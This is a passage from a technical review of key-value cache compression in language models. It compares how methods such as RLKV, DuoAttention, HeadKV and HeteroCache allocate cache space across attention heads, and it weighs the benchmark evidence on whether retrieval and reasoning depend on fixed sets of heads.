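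The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two ratios, 2r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is high only if both ratios are high. With O = 0.3, D = 0.2 and S = 0.1, the ratios are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The 2026 version also uses a harmonic mean, and counts attention to wrong answers and missed attention to the right answer as separate errors. The method then gives each head a small fixed budget and splits the rest among the heads according to their scores, much like HeadKV.

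With 64 cache entries per head, Llama-3-8B averaged 38.26 on 16 LongBench datasets using REAL and 34.38 using HeadKV-R2. It averaged 41.86 with the full cache. When Li and colleagues replaced the head scores with random ones, the average fell to about half of REAL's, roughly the same as SnapKV's with equal budgets. So the gain comes from giving more space to the right heads, as in Gu and colleagues' shuffling experiment. When the lowest-scoring heads got the most space, the model answered questions with irrelevant text.

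REAL's lead over the older methods is less certain. Its tables give SnapKV an average of 13.0 on the six question-answering datasets with 64 entries, while Fu and colleagues reported 24.16 for the same model and nominal budget. The two teams may have counted entries differently or used different settings.

Scores for individual datasets are more useful for comparing tasks. The next table shows how much of the full-cache score REAL kept on Llama-3-8B, depending on whether the model processed the question before the cache was cut.

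| Dataset | Question known, 64 entries per head | Question hidden, 10% of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 100% | 55% |
| PassageRetrieval-en (finding a passage) | 100% | 54% |
| LCC (completing code) | 100% | 43% |
| TREC (classifying questions) | 90% | 44% |
| Qasper (questions on research papers) | 74% | 70% |
| GovReport (summarizing reports) | 69% | 61% |

Report summarization is the weakest of these tasks when the question is visible during cache compression. When the question is hidden until afterward, code completion and classification fall below it, even though keeping 10% of a typical LongBench text still leaves several hundred entries per head. Hiding the question hurts summarization little, because a request for a summary doesn't point to particular passages.

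### How much the head maps overlap

Liu and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with rankings by retrieval score and by R2 score. They measured the overlap between the top k heads of two rankings by dividing the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one. Two random lists of 20% of the heads would have an overlap of about 0.11, because they would share a fifth of their members. The real top-20% lists overlapped substantially. The rankings differed more clearly between the 20th and 60th percentiles, and SGD-KV gave relatively more space to early layers than HeadKV did.

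The summarization test and the needle tests rank mostly the same heads at the top, and their rankings differ mainly further down. This fits the earlier results, in which the summarization score was worse for choosing a quarter of the heads but better for dividing cache space among all of them. Some overlap with retrieval heads was likely anyway, because the score favors heads that attend to repeated words.

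For REAL, Li and colleagues scored heads once with their artificial needles and once with needles taken from LongBench tasks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87 for NarrativeQA and 0.78 for 2WikiMQA. This supports using the artificial needles for question answering, but it doesn't show how many of REAL's top heads are also retrieval heads.

*Task-KV* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) found larger differences between tasks with another measure. It averaged the value vectors that each head reads, weighted by attention, and looked for heads whose result was far from their layer's average. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, the three heads farthest from the average in each layer differed between retrieval, summarization and code completion. The method chooses heads again for each prompt, and with 40% of the cache it came close to full-cache results on summarization. However, a head can be far from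 the average because it reads unusual information from nearby text, so the measure doesn't show whether a head needs cached tokens from far back in the text.

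## Does long step-by-step reasoning depend on other heads?

In the travel-planning test, the model failed while writing its answer. Reasoning models write far more because they work through a problem in text before answering. On competition mathematics, they often produce 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per problem, according to *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (Li, 2026). The question may take up only one or two hundred tokens, so nearly all the distant text is the model's own. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) points out that many compression methods target long prompts and have rarely been tested on tasks with long outputs.

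Errors can also build up in long reasoning, because the model reads what it has already written and a wrong line becomes a premise for the next one. In a needle test, by contrast, errors from the truncated heads don't change the distant text. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the solution, a 50-token answer would avoid such an error 99.5% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer only 37%. Real models notice some of their mistakes, so the decline need not be this steep.

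Du and colleagues compared three reasoning models with instruction-following models from the same families. They tested DuoAttention, H2O and R-KV, which was designed for reasoning models and evicts tokens that receive little attention or resemble other tokens in the cache. All three methods harmed the reasoning models much more. Du and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning models' longer outputs. Longer outputs do make the compression more severe, because a window of 80 entries covers half of a 160-token answer but only 1% of an 8,000-token one.

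### Training gates on right and wrong answers

Du and colleagues developed RLKV to find the heads that reasoning needs, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Like DuoAttention, RLKV trains one gate for each KV head. DuoAttention trains its gates on fixed texts, so the gated model never has to continue from its own mistakes. RLKV instead has the gated model write complete solutions to mathematics problems, and adjusts the gates according to whether the final answers are right.

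The model writes four solutions to each problem. Solution i gets a reward r_i, which is high if its answer is correct, and an advantage that compares it with the other three:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, three right answers and one wrong one have advantages of about 0.58 and −1.73. Training then maximizes

(1/4) Σ_i min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i) A_i) − β × (average gate)

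where ρ_i is the probability of solution i under the current gates, divided by its probability under the gates that produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio close to 1, which prevents sudden jumps. The first term moves the gates so that correct solutions become more likely. The second is an L1 penalty like DuoAttention's.

With a constant β, training collapses. As the gates fall, the model solves fewer problems, and often all four solutions to a problem are wrong. Their rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the first term doesn't push the gates back up. The penalty still pushes them down, so the model fails even more often, until it can no longer recover.

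Du and colleagues therefore multiply β by exp(r̄) − 1, where r̄ is the average reward of the four solutions, and switch the penalty off when r̄ is at or below a threshold of 0.5 or 0.55. The multiplier is 1.72 if all four answers are right, 1.12 if three are, and zero if two or fewer are. The gates thus keep falling until the model gets some answers wrong, and then the penalty weakens.

They also trained only on problems that the model could already solve with its full cache, because harder problems gave too few correct answers to learn from. The training set had 3,000 problems, with solutions of up to 8,000 tokens. After training, the heads with the highest gates keep full context, and the others keep the first 16 tokens and the latest 64.

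### How many heads can lose distant text

The next table shows the head sparsity at which Du and colleagues call the result near-lossless, and the change in score in points. GSM8K, Math500 and AIME24 are mathematics tests of increasing difficulty. MBPP is the set of short programming problems that DuoAttention also used, and the last four rows are subjects from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B-R1 | Qwen-2.5-7B-R1 | Qwen-3-4B-Thinking |
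|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.4 (−2.4) | 0.4 (+1.0) | 0.4 (−0.7) |
| Math500 | 0.4 (+1.6) | 0.4 (−1.8) | 0.6 (−2.0) |
| AIME24 | 0.4 (+3.3) | 0.2 (+6.7) | 0.4 (+6.7) |
| MBPP | 0.4 (+1.2) | 0.2 (0.0) | 0.4 (−0.2) |
| Chemistry | 0.4 (−0.2) | 0.4 (+2.2) | 0.4 (+5.8) |
| Computer science | 0.2 (+0.7) | 0.5 (−2.7) | 0.6 (+7.0) |
| Law | 0.6 (−1.2) | 0.5 (+0.2) | 0.6 (+6.0) |
| Physics | 0.4 (−1.0) | 0.4 (−2.4) | 0.4 (+2.0) |

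Du and colleagues describe the heads that need full context as a small subset. But the sparsity is 0.4 in 15 of the 24 cells, so 60% of the KV heads in those cells still attend to the whole text. This is partly due to grouped-query attention, and they attribute Qwen-2.5-7B-R1's lower tolerance for truncation to its groups of seven query heads.

Small differences in these scores mean little. AIME24 has 30 problems, so a gain of 6.7 points is two more correct answers. With its full cache, Llama-3.1-8B-R1 scored 83.0, 80.8 and 79.4 on Math500 in three parts of the same paper that used different software and settings.

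### Truncating the highest-scoring heads first

Du and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ranking the heads by RLKV's gates and truncating a growing share of them, starting with the highest-ranked. They repeated this with DuoAttention's ranking and with a random order.

In Llama-3.1-8B-R1 and Qwen-2.5-7B-R1, accuracy fell much faster with RLKV's ranking than with either of the other rankings. This is good evidence that both models need at least some of RLKV's top heads to have access to distant text. It also shows that DuoAttention's gates, which were trained on passkeys, ranked some of those heads too low.

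Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was about equally sensitive to the two rankings. But when they were used to choose which heads to keep, RLKV scored 75.6 on Math500 at a sparsity of 0.6, compared with 53.8 for DuoAttention. One explanation is that the two methods largely agree on the top heads but disagree on those in the middle, where a cut at 0.6 falls.

The next table compares RLKV with DuoAttention and with KVzip, which ranks heads by their attention while the model repeats a text.

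| Model and task | Full cache | DuoAttention, 0.2 | RLKV, 0.2 | DuoAttention, 0.6 | KVzip, 0.6 | RLKV, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-R1, Math500 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-R1, MBPP | 62.6 | 62.0 | 62.8 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-R1, Math500 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 89.0 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-R1, MBPP | 63.2 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 39.2 | 40.2 |
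| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, Math500 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 53.8 | 71.2 | 75.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, MBPP | 81.2 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 63.8 | 55.2 |

At a sparsity of 0.2, RLKV and DuoAttention score within a point of each other on Llama and Qwen-3, and differ clearly only on Qwen-2.5-7B-R1. Four fifths of the heads still keep full context at this sparsity, so a ranking would have to be quite bad to leave out many of the heads that matter.

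At 0.6 the rankings give different results, but RLKV has an advantage on Math500 because it trained on mathematics. On programming, RLKV beats KVzip by 12 points with Llama and by one point with Qwen-2.5, but trails it by almost nine points with Qwen-3. So a ranking based on copying text can do as well as one based on solving problems, or better, at least in one model. All three models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether larger ones would show the same pattern.

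### Reasoning over a long input

LongReason contains reasoning questions about long inputs. Du and colleagues used 400 questions with inputs of about 64,000 tokens and a total length of 70,000, almost nine times the longest text in RLKV's training.

| Head sparsity | DuoAttention, Llama-3.1-8B-R1 | RLKV, Llama-3.1-8B-R1 | DuoAttention, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | RLKV, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
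| 0 (full cache) | 49.25 | 49.25 | 70.25 | 70.25 |
| 0.2 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 69.75 | 68.5 |
| 0.4 | 48.75 | 52.5 | 63.25 | 68.25 |
| 0.6 | 35.25 | 45.25 | 55.5 | 58.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With 400 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 2.5 points. RLKV's ten-point lead on Llama at 0.6 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its 2.75-point lead on Qwen-3 could be.

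Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning-critical heads are distinct from retrieval heads, but the LongReason results cast doubt on this. A model must find facts in a 64,000-token input to answer a question about it, and the heads chosen on short mathematics problems worked at least about as well as those chosen on passkeys. The two groups may overlap heavily, and choosing heads on passkeys may identify only some of the heads that retrieve.

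Other experiments tie reasoning to retrieval. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that masking retrieval heads seriously impaired Mistral-7B's step-by-step reasoning because the model missed important information in the question. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, masking such heads lowered scores by an average of 24.3 points on direct answers and 38.8 points with step-by-step reasoning. The larger loss may mean that each step requires another lookup, or just that longer answers give the masked model more chances to make mistakes. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examined single steps and found that removing the heads that had located the relevant item in similar problems impaired the next step more than removing random heads from the same layers.

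A model can find the right item and still get a step wrong, though. *DySCO* describes a task in which a model traces a path through a list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%, but at most steps the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%. Something after retrieval must have failed, and other heads may well be involved.

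An experiment could show that some heads serve reasoning in particular only if removing them hurt reasoning but not short answers about distant text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), removing heads selected for step-by-step reasoning also caused errors in direct answers and plain arithmetic, so those heads evidently support more than step-by-step reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports heads that focus on a few earlier sentences of the reasoning. In Qwen-14B, such heads gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, but a Llama reasoning model showed no such difference.

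### How the answers go wrong

Du and colleagues sorted the failures on problems that the full-cache model had solved into endless repetition, wrong results, and answers that ran past the length limit. They report that cutting retrieval heads mostly produces overlong answers, while cutting reasoning-critical heads produces repetition and wrong results. Qwen-3-4B-Thinking did not follow this pattern on Math500 and MBPP at a sparsity of 0.8.

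It isn't entirely clear which heads had their caches cut in this comparison. In the paper's opening experiment, overlong answers came from DuoAttention, which protects the caches of retrieval heads and cuts those of the others. Du and colleagues also attribute the scarcity of overlong answers in the second group to the model's reasoning being preserved. That explanation fits better if the test kept the caches of reasoning-critical heads than if it cut them. The error types are therefore weak evidence that each kind of head has a distinct function.

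The length limit, which was 8,192 tokens for most tasks, also matters because compression often makes reasoning longer. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports that with R-KV at a compression rate of 25%, the same Llama model's average MATH-500 solution grew from 4,410 to 7,892 tokens. Du and colleagues found that DuoAttention also often needed much longer solutions, even when it reached the right answer, so a higher limit might let it solve some of the problems it failed.

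Li tested Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with a version of SnapKV that kept the prompt and 512 other entries per head. In 91% of runs, the model was still writing at 32,000 tokens, compared with 10% with the full cache. Raising the limit to 38,912 tokens let 22 of the 49 unfinished full-cache runs finish, but only 2 of the 437 compressed ones. In one run, the model found the right probability in the first tenth of its output and spent the rest checking it. Li suspects that eviction deletes the record of each check, so the model checks again, but has not tested this.

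### Recent text and the question

Much of RLKV's loss at a sparsity of 0.8 comes from the small window. Du and colleagues varied the window size for Llama-3.1-8B-R1 on Math500, where the model scored 80.8 with the full cache.

| Entries in each truncated head | Sparsity 0.2 | Sparsity 0.4 | Sparsity 0.6 | Sparsity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (16 first, 64 recent) | 78.2 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
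| 160 (32 first, 128 recent) | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 55.6 |
| 320 (64 first, 256 recent) | 79.8 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 64.6 |

At a sparsity of 0.8, keeping 320 entries instead of 80 in each compressed head recovers 24 of the 40 points lost, bringing the score to 64.6. For a text of 4,400 tokens, this raises memory use from 21.5% to 25.8% of the full cache. The same extra memory could give full context to only about another 4% of the heads. If accuracy rises evenly between the measured sparsities, that would bring the score to about 48.

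The training window was larger still, with the first 128 tokens and the 256 most recent ones. A head that relies on text 200 tokens back could still read that text during training and end with a low gate, but an 80-entry window would cut it off. So the collapse at 0.8 partly reflects a need for fairly recent text, and is weak evidence about which heads need distant text.

Once the model has written 64 tokens, the truncated heads can also no longer attend directly to the question. Du and colleagues' mathematics prompt puts general instructions first and the question last, so the 16 initial tokens these heads keep contain none of it.

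Keeping the prompt in the cache may matter a great deal for long reasoning. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limited every head of Qwen3-4B to 1,024 cache entries on MATH500. The model scored 24.6% when each head kept only recent tokens, and 84.3% when each head kept the prompt and filled the remaining space with recent tokens. With the full cache, it scored 93.9%. Even in the 84.3% setup, no head could read the middle of a long solution. Wang and colleagues explain that a model keeps restating the results it still needs, whereas the question appears only once.

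Some of RLKV's reasoning-critical heads may therefore be the ones that reread the question. Letting every truncated head keep the prompt would test this, and would add perhaps one or two hundred entries per head. The hardest problems would probably still need full-context heads. In Li's test, every head kept the whole prompt, but Qwen3-8B scored only 9.4% on AIME with 512 further entries, compared with 69.8% with the full cache.

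Wang and colleagues also planted a fact in the middle of a solution and controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight KV heads kept it. The model recovered the fact in 3% of trials when only the best single head kept it, 60% with two heads, 83% with three, and 99% with all eight. A head can therefore look useless alone but help when combined with others, and ranking heads individually may miss this.

### How much space heads need during decoding

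In *ReasonAlloc*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each head uses while a model reasons. For each head, they counted the fewest tokens whose attention weights add up to 93% of the total. Some heads needed nearly 500 tokens, while others in the same layer needed fewer than 50.

Demand was high in the early layers, lower and uneven in the middle layers, and high again near the end, a pattern called the "Reasoning Wave". Within a single model, the pattern was similar for mathematics, programming and questions about long texts. Differences between models were about 3.8 times as large as differences between tasks. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning uses an entirely different part of the model, although the comparison covers whole layers rather than individual heads.

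As in Ada-KV, the count measures how widely a head spreads its attention, not how far back it looks.

ReasonAlloc sets each layer's budget in advance and redivides it among the heads every 128 tokens. Like Ada-KV, it counts how many of the layer's highest-scoring entries belong to each head, but it divides the budget in proportion to the square roots of those counts. If two heads have counts of 400 and 100, the square roots are 20 and 10, so they get 333 and 167 of 500 entries. Each head also gets a minimum budget, because a head that lost most of its entries would have few left to count toward a larger budget later.

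The table shows the same Llama reasoning model's scores on AIME 2024. Every row uses R-KV to choose which cache entries to keep. The model scored 50.42 with the full cache.

| Budgets | 256 entries | 512 entries | 1,024 entries | 3,072 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10.42 | 28.33 | 45.42 | 51.25 |
| Adapted to layers only | 13.32 | 30.83 | 42.50 | 44.18 |
| Adapted to heads only | 17.50 | 31.66 | 45.82 | 51.69 |
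| Adapted to both | 20.00 | 32.08 | 49.17 | 52.92 |

With 256 entries, adapting the budgets to heads recovers 7 of the 40 points lost, while doubling every head's budget recovers 18. The scores are also noisy. With budgets adapted to layers only, the model scored 55.00 with 2,560 entries but only 44.18 with 3,072. On MATH-500 with 256 entries, adapting budgets to both layers and heads gained 6.4 points for this model but only 1.2 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

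Liu and colleagues report that the heads' needs change from step to step, so a cache budget that suits one step may be wrong later. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crystal-KV*, found a similar pattern for individual cache entries. The parts of the reasoning that mattered most for the final answer received attention only occasionally during the reasoning, with long gaps in between. A head that makes little use of distant text at one step may therefore still need it later.

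The AIME test doesn't show how much these shifts matter, because it compares changing budgets only with equal ones. Fixed but unequal budgets might work as well as changing ones. Holding each head's budget at its average over the whole solution would separate the benefit of following the shifts from the benefit of giving some heads more space throughout.

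## Is there one fixed set of necessary heads?

RazorAttention, DuoAttention and HeadKV each test a model's heads once and then apply the result to every text. If this works because a model has one fixed set of heads that need access to distant text, different tests should identify mostly the same heads, and the set should not change as the model generates text.

### What each test rewards

The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues rewards heads that point at the exact word the model is copying into its answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, look at an earlier moment, when the model reads the question. They add up the attention that each head directs from the question to the passages needed for the answer:

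query-focused score = (1/|q|) Σ_i Σ_j a_ij

Here i runs over the |q| tokens of the question, j runs over the tokens of the relevant passages, and a_ij is the head's attention from i to j. A head can score high without copying anything. The test needs labels for the relevant passages but not answers to the questions. A set of 70 questions about long chat histories was enough to run it.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, also penalize attention to the wrong passages. Each of their prompts has one passage that answers the question and 49 that merely look relevant. If s⁺ is the head's attention to the right passage, calculated as above, and s_k is its attention to wrong passage k, then

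contrastive score = exp(s⁺/T) / [exp(s⁺/T) + Σ_k exp(s_k/T)]

T sets how sharply the score separates heads, and is 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose there is only one wrong passage. Head A puts 0.30 of its attention on the right passage and 0.50 on the wrong one, while head B puts 0.10 on the right one and 0.02 on the wrong one. Head A has the higher query-focused score, 0.30 to 0.10, but head B has the higher contrastive score, 0.69 to 0.12.

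### How far the lists agree

Tran and colleagues ranked the 1,024 query heads of Llama-3.1-8B by each of the three scores. The table shows how many heads the contrastive list shares with each of the other two. The last column shows how many two random lists would share on average.

| Heads in each list | Shared with needle heads | Shared with query-focused heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
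| 8 | 0 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 16 | 27 | 1 |
| 64 | 30 | 53 | 4 |

The top eight heads look almost unrelated to the needle heads, but half of the top 32 are the same. A head that ranks third on one test and twentieth on another appears in only one of the top-eight lists but in both of the top-32 lists. Zhang and colleagues compared their own list with the needle heads in the same model and also found more agreement in longer lists, with 8 shared heads in the top 32 and 32 in the top 64.

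The choice of test questions explains little of the disagreement, and the choice of score changes the list of heads much more. When Tran and colleagues repeated their test on two separate draws of 1,000 questions, the top-eight lists shared 7.3 heads on average. When they switched from general questions to biomedical, scientific, financial or fact-checking ones, at least six of the eight heads stayed on the list. Zhang and colleagues compared three separate samples of 128 questions, and any two of the resulting top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads.

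For cache compression, the lists overlap a little more than these counts show, because four neighbouring query heads share each KV head in this model. The contrastive and query-focused top eights have three query heads in common. In layer 14, each list also includes one head from each of two pairs that share a KV head (heads 29 and 31, and heads 20 and 22). The two lists therefore have five of their eight KV heads in common. The contrastive and needle lists still share no KV heads.

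DuoAttention keeps far more heads than any of these lists contain. At its usual setting for Llama-3-8B, which has the same layout, it keeps 128 of the 256 KV heads. Of the three top-64 lists, the contrastive and needle lists together contain 98 different query heads, and the query-focused list adds at most 11. Even if there were 109 and each used a different KV head, 128 KV heads would be enough to include them all. Tests with no overlap in their top eight heads could therefore lead to keeping nearly the same half of the KV heads.

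Two selections of half the heads need not match. Two random halves would share half of their heads on average, so overlap at that size is informative only when it is well above 50%. In the SGD-KV comparison, rankings from different tests diverged most between the 20th and 60th percentiles, a range that includes the cutoff for keeping half the heads.

### Which list matters more to the model

Low overlap between the lists matters partly because the heads on them are not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 heads from each of two lists in Llama-3.1-8B and ran the needle test. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely, while masking the needle heads did much less harm. The copying score therefore misses heads that the model needs even for the test on which the score is based. Since the masking removed each head entirely, some of the damage may come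 from losing what those heads do with nearby text.

A likely reason is that a model has to locate the needle before it can copy it, and the query-focused score is sensitive to that earlier step. If so, the list of necessary heads depends on when the compression method cuts the cache. A head that locates the passage while the model reads the question needs distant text at that point, but may not need it once the answer has begun. Cutting the cache before the question arrives would disable such a head, while cutting it afterwards might do no harm.

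Tran and colleagues compared the lists differently, using the heads' attention to rank search results. On 15 search datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.1 with the top eight contrastive heads, 51.3 with the query-focused ones, 50.0 with the needle heads and 50.2 with all heads. These scores measure how well each set's attention identifies relevant passages. The researchers didn't remove any heads from the model's computation to see what it could no longer answer, so the results don't show which heads the model relies on.

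### Heads that take turns

All these scores are averages over many tokens and texts. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead apply the copying test separately to each token of the answer. Their needle is a random string of letters and digits, which the model can't have learned in training. They label a head as active at a step if its largest attention weight falls on a token of the needle and the model writes that token.

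In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step, and 238 were active at least once. The active heads changed quickly, and on average only 28% of the heads active at either of two neighbouring steps were active at both. By the same measure, the overlap between the active heads and the static top 20, the 20 heads with the highest average scores, was 35%.

The second figure makes the mismatch look larger than it is, because 13 heads can't fill a list of 20. If every active head were on the list, the overlap would still be only 13/20, or 0.65. For n active heads, a list of m heads and an overlap of J, the number of active heads on the list is

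J(n + m) / (1 + J)

Lin and colleagues also report the overlap for longer static lists, so we can apply the formula to those too. The results are approximate because n and J are averages over many steps.

| Static list | Reported overlap | Active heads on the list | Share of the 13 active heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 66% |
| Top 50 | 0.21 | 10.9 | 84% |
| Top 100 | 0.12 | 12.4 | 96% |

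The overlap falls because the lists grow while the number of active heads stays the same. Lin and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that even long static lists miss most of the active heads, but the top 100 heads, a tenth of the model, include nearly all the heads that are copying at a typical step. The same calculation gives at least 90% of the copying heads for each of the other four models in the paper.

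The retrieval heads in use change from token to token, but on this task most of them come from a group small enough for every head in it to keep its full cache. RazorAttention protects 15% of query heads and DuoAttention protects half of the KV heads, so either fixed assignment is large enough to include the whole group. HeadKV is more vulnerable to these changes because it gives small budgets to heads with low average scores.

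### Masking heads at the moment they copy

To test whether other heads can replace the active ones, Lin and colleagues let the model choose a token at each step, recorded which heads were active, discarded the token, and ran the step again with those heads masked. For comparison, they masked either the static top heads or random heads, matching the average number of active heads.

Masking the active heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail at almost every text length and needle position, while masking static or random heads made it fail at only some. In another test, with texts of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked active heads rose to 20. Other heads began to copy once the active ones were masked, including between 4.5 and 7 of the static top 20 at the peak, but the answers were still wrong.

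This is good evidence that the model needs the active heads at the moment they are copying. It is weaker evidence against a fixed list, because the comparison favours the active heads in several ways:

- The experimenters choose them after seeing which token the model is about to write, while a fixed list will always include some heads that are idle at that step.
- The number of active heads varies widely, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so at the steps where many heads are copying, the fixed mask removes fewer heads.
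- The answer counts as correct only if the whole string is right, so, as in travel planning, a small loss at each step can cause a large fall in the score.

A better control would mask the heads that were active at a different step of the same answer. If that did much less damage, the timing of a head's activity would matter, not just its membership in the group.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern on HotpotQA. They scored each head by the share of its attention to distant text that fell on the supporting facts. Masking the current top-scoring heads again hurt Llama-3.1-8B far more than masking static or random heads.

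Changing the heads at each step had a smaller advantage when the heads determined which text the model could read. In this test, the model saw only the parts of the text that five selected heads attended to most. The five were either fixed or predicted at each step by a small trained network from the model's internal state. Changing the heads raised the HotpotQA score (out of 100) from 51.0 to 55.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.5 to 1.9 points for three other models, but lowered it from 53.9 to 49.9 for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 37 with random heads, so a good fixed list of five provides most of the benefit. With ten heads, the fixed list did no better than random heads and the changing list led by only a point, so the result depends a lot on the setup.

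### Following the drift

Some newer compression methods try to follow these changes. *HeteroCache* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives more cache space to heads whose attention drifts. It compares the tokens a head attends to most at the end of the prompt with those it attends to most at each later step. The head's stability is the median share of tokens that stay the same. Heads with compressed caches get space in inverse proportion to their stability, so a head with a stability of 0.4 gets twice as many entries as one with 0.8.

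Shi and colleagues presented the method at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. It also groups heads in the same layer that attend to similar tokens. One head in each group keeps its full cache on the graphics processor. The others keep only selected entries there, with a complete copy in main memory. When the attention of the head with the full cache drifts far enough, the system fetches the entries that head now attends to for the rest of the group. Unstable heads that resemble no other head also keep their full cache.

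With HeteroCache keeping 30% of the cache on the graphics processor, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 49.97 on LongBench, compared with 50.55 with the full cache and at most 46.93 with three competing methods. But Shi and colleagues didn't compare HeteroCache with DuoAttention or HeadKV. The score also doesn't show that the compressed heads don't need distant text, because most of them can still retrieve it.

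HeteroCache still relies on fixed assignments. It uses 50 Wikipedia samples to set the head groups and the division of cache space in advance, and only the contents of the caches change while the model writes. Shi and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qasper with Llama-3.1-8B. The full method scored 46.00, compared with 44.97 when equal budgets replaced the unequal ones and 45.32 when the updates were turned off. The fixed part of the design contributed slightly more than the changing part, although these are single runs on one dataset with short answers, where attention has little time to shift during generation.

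### New budgets for every prompt

*ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets new budgets for each prompt but keeps them fixed while the model writes. For each head, it averages the attention that each earlier token receives from the last 32 prompt tokens, then takes the largest average. A high maximum should mean that the head concentrates on a few tokens and needs little space. The method guarantees every head 20% of an equal share of the layer's space and divides the rest in inverse proportion to these maximums. If two heads have maximums of 0.5 and 0.1, the second gets five times as much of the remaining space as the first. Heads whose maximum is below 0.01 get only the guaranteed share, because the measure is unreliable for them.

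The table shows average scores on 16 LongBench datasets. SnapKV's budgets are equal, while Ada-KV's also adapt to each prompt.

| Model and entries per head | SnapKV | ChampionKV | Ada-KV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, 64 | 40.06 | 41.78 | 42.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 128 | 43.58 | 44.16 | 44.84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 512 | 47.18 | 47.61 | 47.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64 | 35.49 | 35.23 | 36.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128 | 37.29 | 37.11 | 38.60 |
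| Llama-3.1-8B, 512 | 41.57 | 41.31 | 41.30 |

On the 70-billion-parameter model, ChampionKV's gain over equal budgets falls from 1.72 points with 64 entries to 0.32 with 2,048. Chen and colleagues found no significant LongBench gain on the two smaller models they tested. HeadKV's fixed budgets beat SnapKV by an average of 3.4 points on Llama-3-8B with 128 entries. This comparison is rough because the models differ and HeadKV also moves space between layers, but it gives no evidence that setting new budgets for each prompt is better in itself.

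The quality of the measure probably matters more. In Gu and colleagues' controlled test, budgets matched to each text scored 8.7 points higher than equal budgets, while budgets from a fixed table scored 3.5 points higher. ChampionKV relies on one number per head, its largest attention weight. In both example heads that Chen and colleagues plot, that weight falls on the first token, the usual attention sink. Two heads could each put half of their attention on the sink, with one putting the rest on one other token and the other spreading it over 1,000 tokens. They would have the same maximum and get the same budget, although the first needs only two entries and the second needs about a thousand.

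### What a fixed assignment averages over

A fixed assignment ranks heads by their average importance over the texts used to choose them. In the simplified model of DuoAttention's training given earlier, a head's gate falls to zero if truncating the head causes an average loss below 0.025. Suppose truncating one head causes a loss of 0.5 on every tenth text and none on the others. The average loss is 0.05, so the head ends with a gate of 0.5 and may well keep its full context, even though truncating it does no harm on 90% of texts. Now suppose truncating another head causes a loss of 1 on one text in a hundred and none on the others. The average loss is 0.01, so this head's gate falls to zero, even though truncating it causes twice as much loss on that one text as truncating the first head causes on any text.

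The mistake would barely change an average score. If the model failed every text that needed the second head, its accuracy would drop by one point, within the noise of many tests described so far. In Lin and colleagues' needle tests, at least 138 heads outside the static top 100 copied part of the needle at some step. Together they made up only about 4% of the active heads, and a dozen others were usually copying at the same time, so the model may never have needed them. An experimenter could test this by truncating these heads and scoring only the answers in which they had been active.

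## How sudden is the collapse, and what causes it?

If several heads can supply the same fact, accuracy may not fall until the last ones are cut off. Some of the losses described so far were this abrupt, such as RLKV's drop on Math500 between head sparsities of 0.6 and 0.8. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) looked for the cause of such drops by checking which heads still held the answer.

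One study tested two methods, FINCH and Ada-KV, that evict tokens instead of truncating heads. Both rank tokens by the attention they are likely to receive later. FINCH removes the lowest-ranked tokens in each chunk of the text, while Ada-KV gives heads unequal cache budgets. The researchers removed 10% to 90% of the cache in two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the main setting, the models received the question only after compression.

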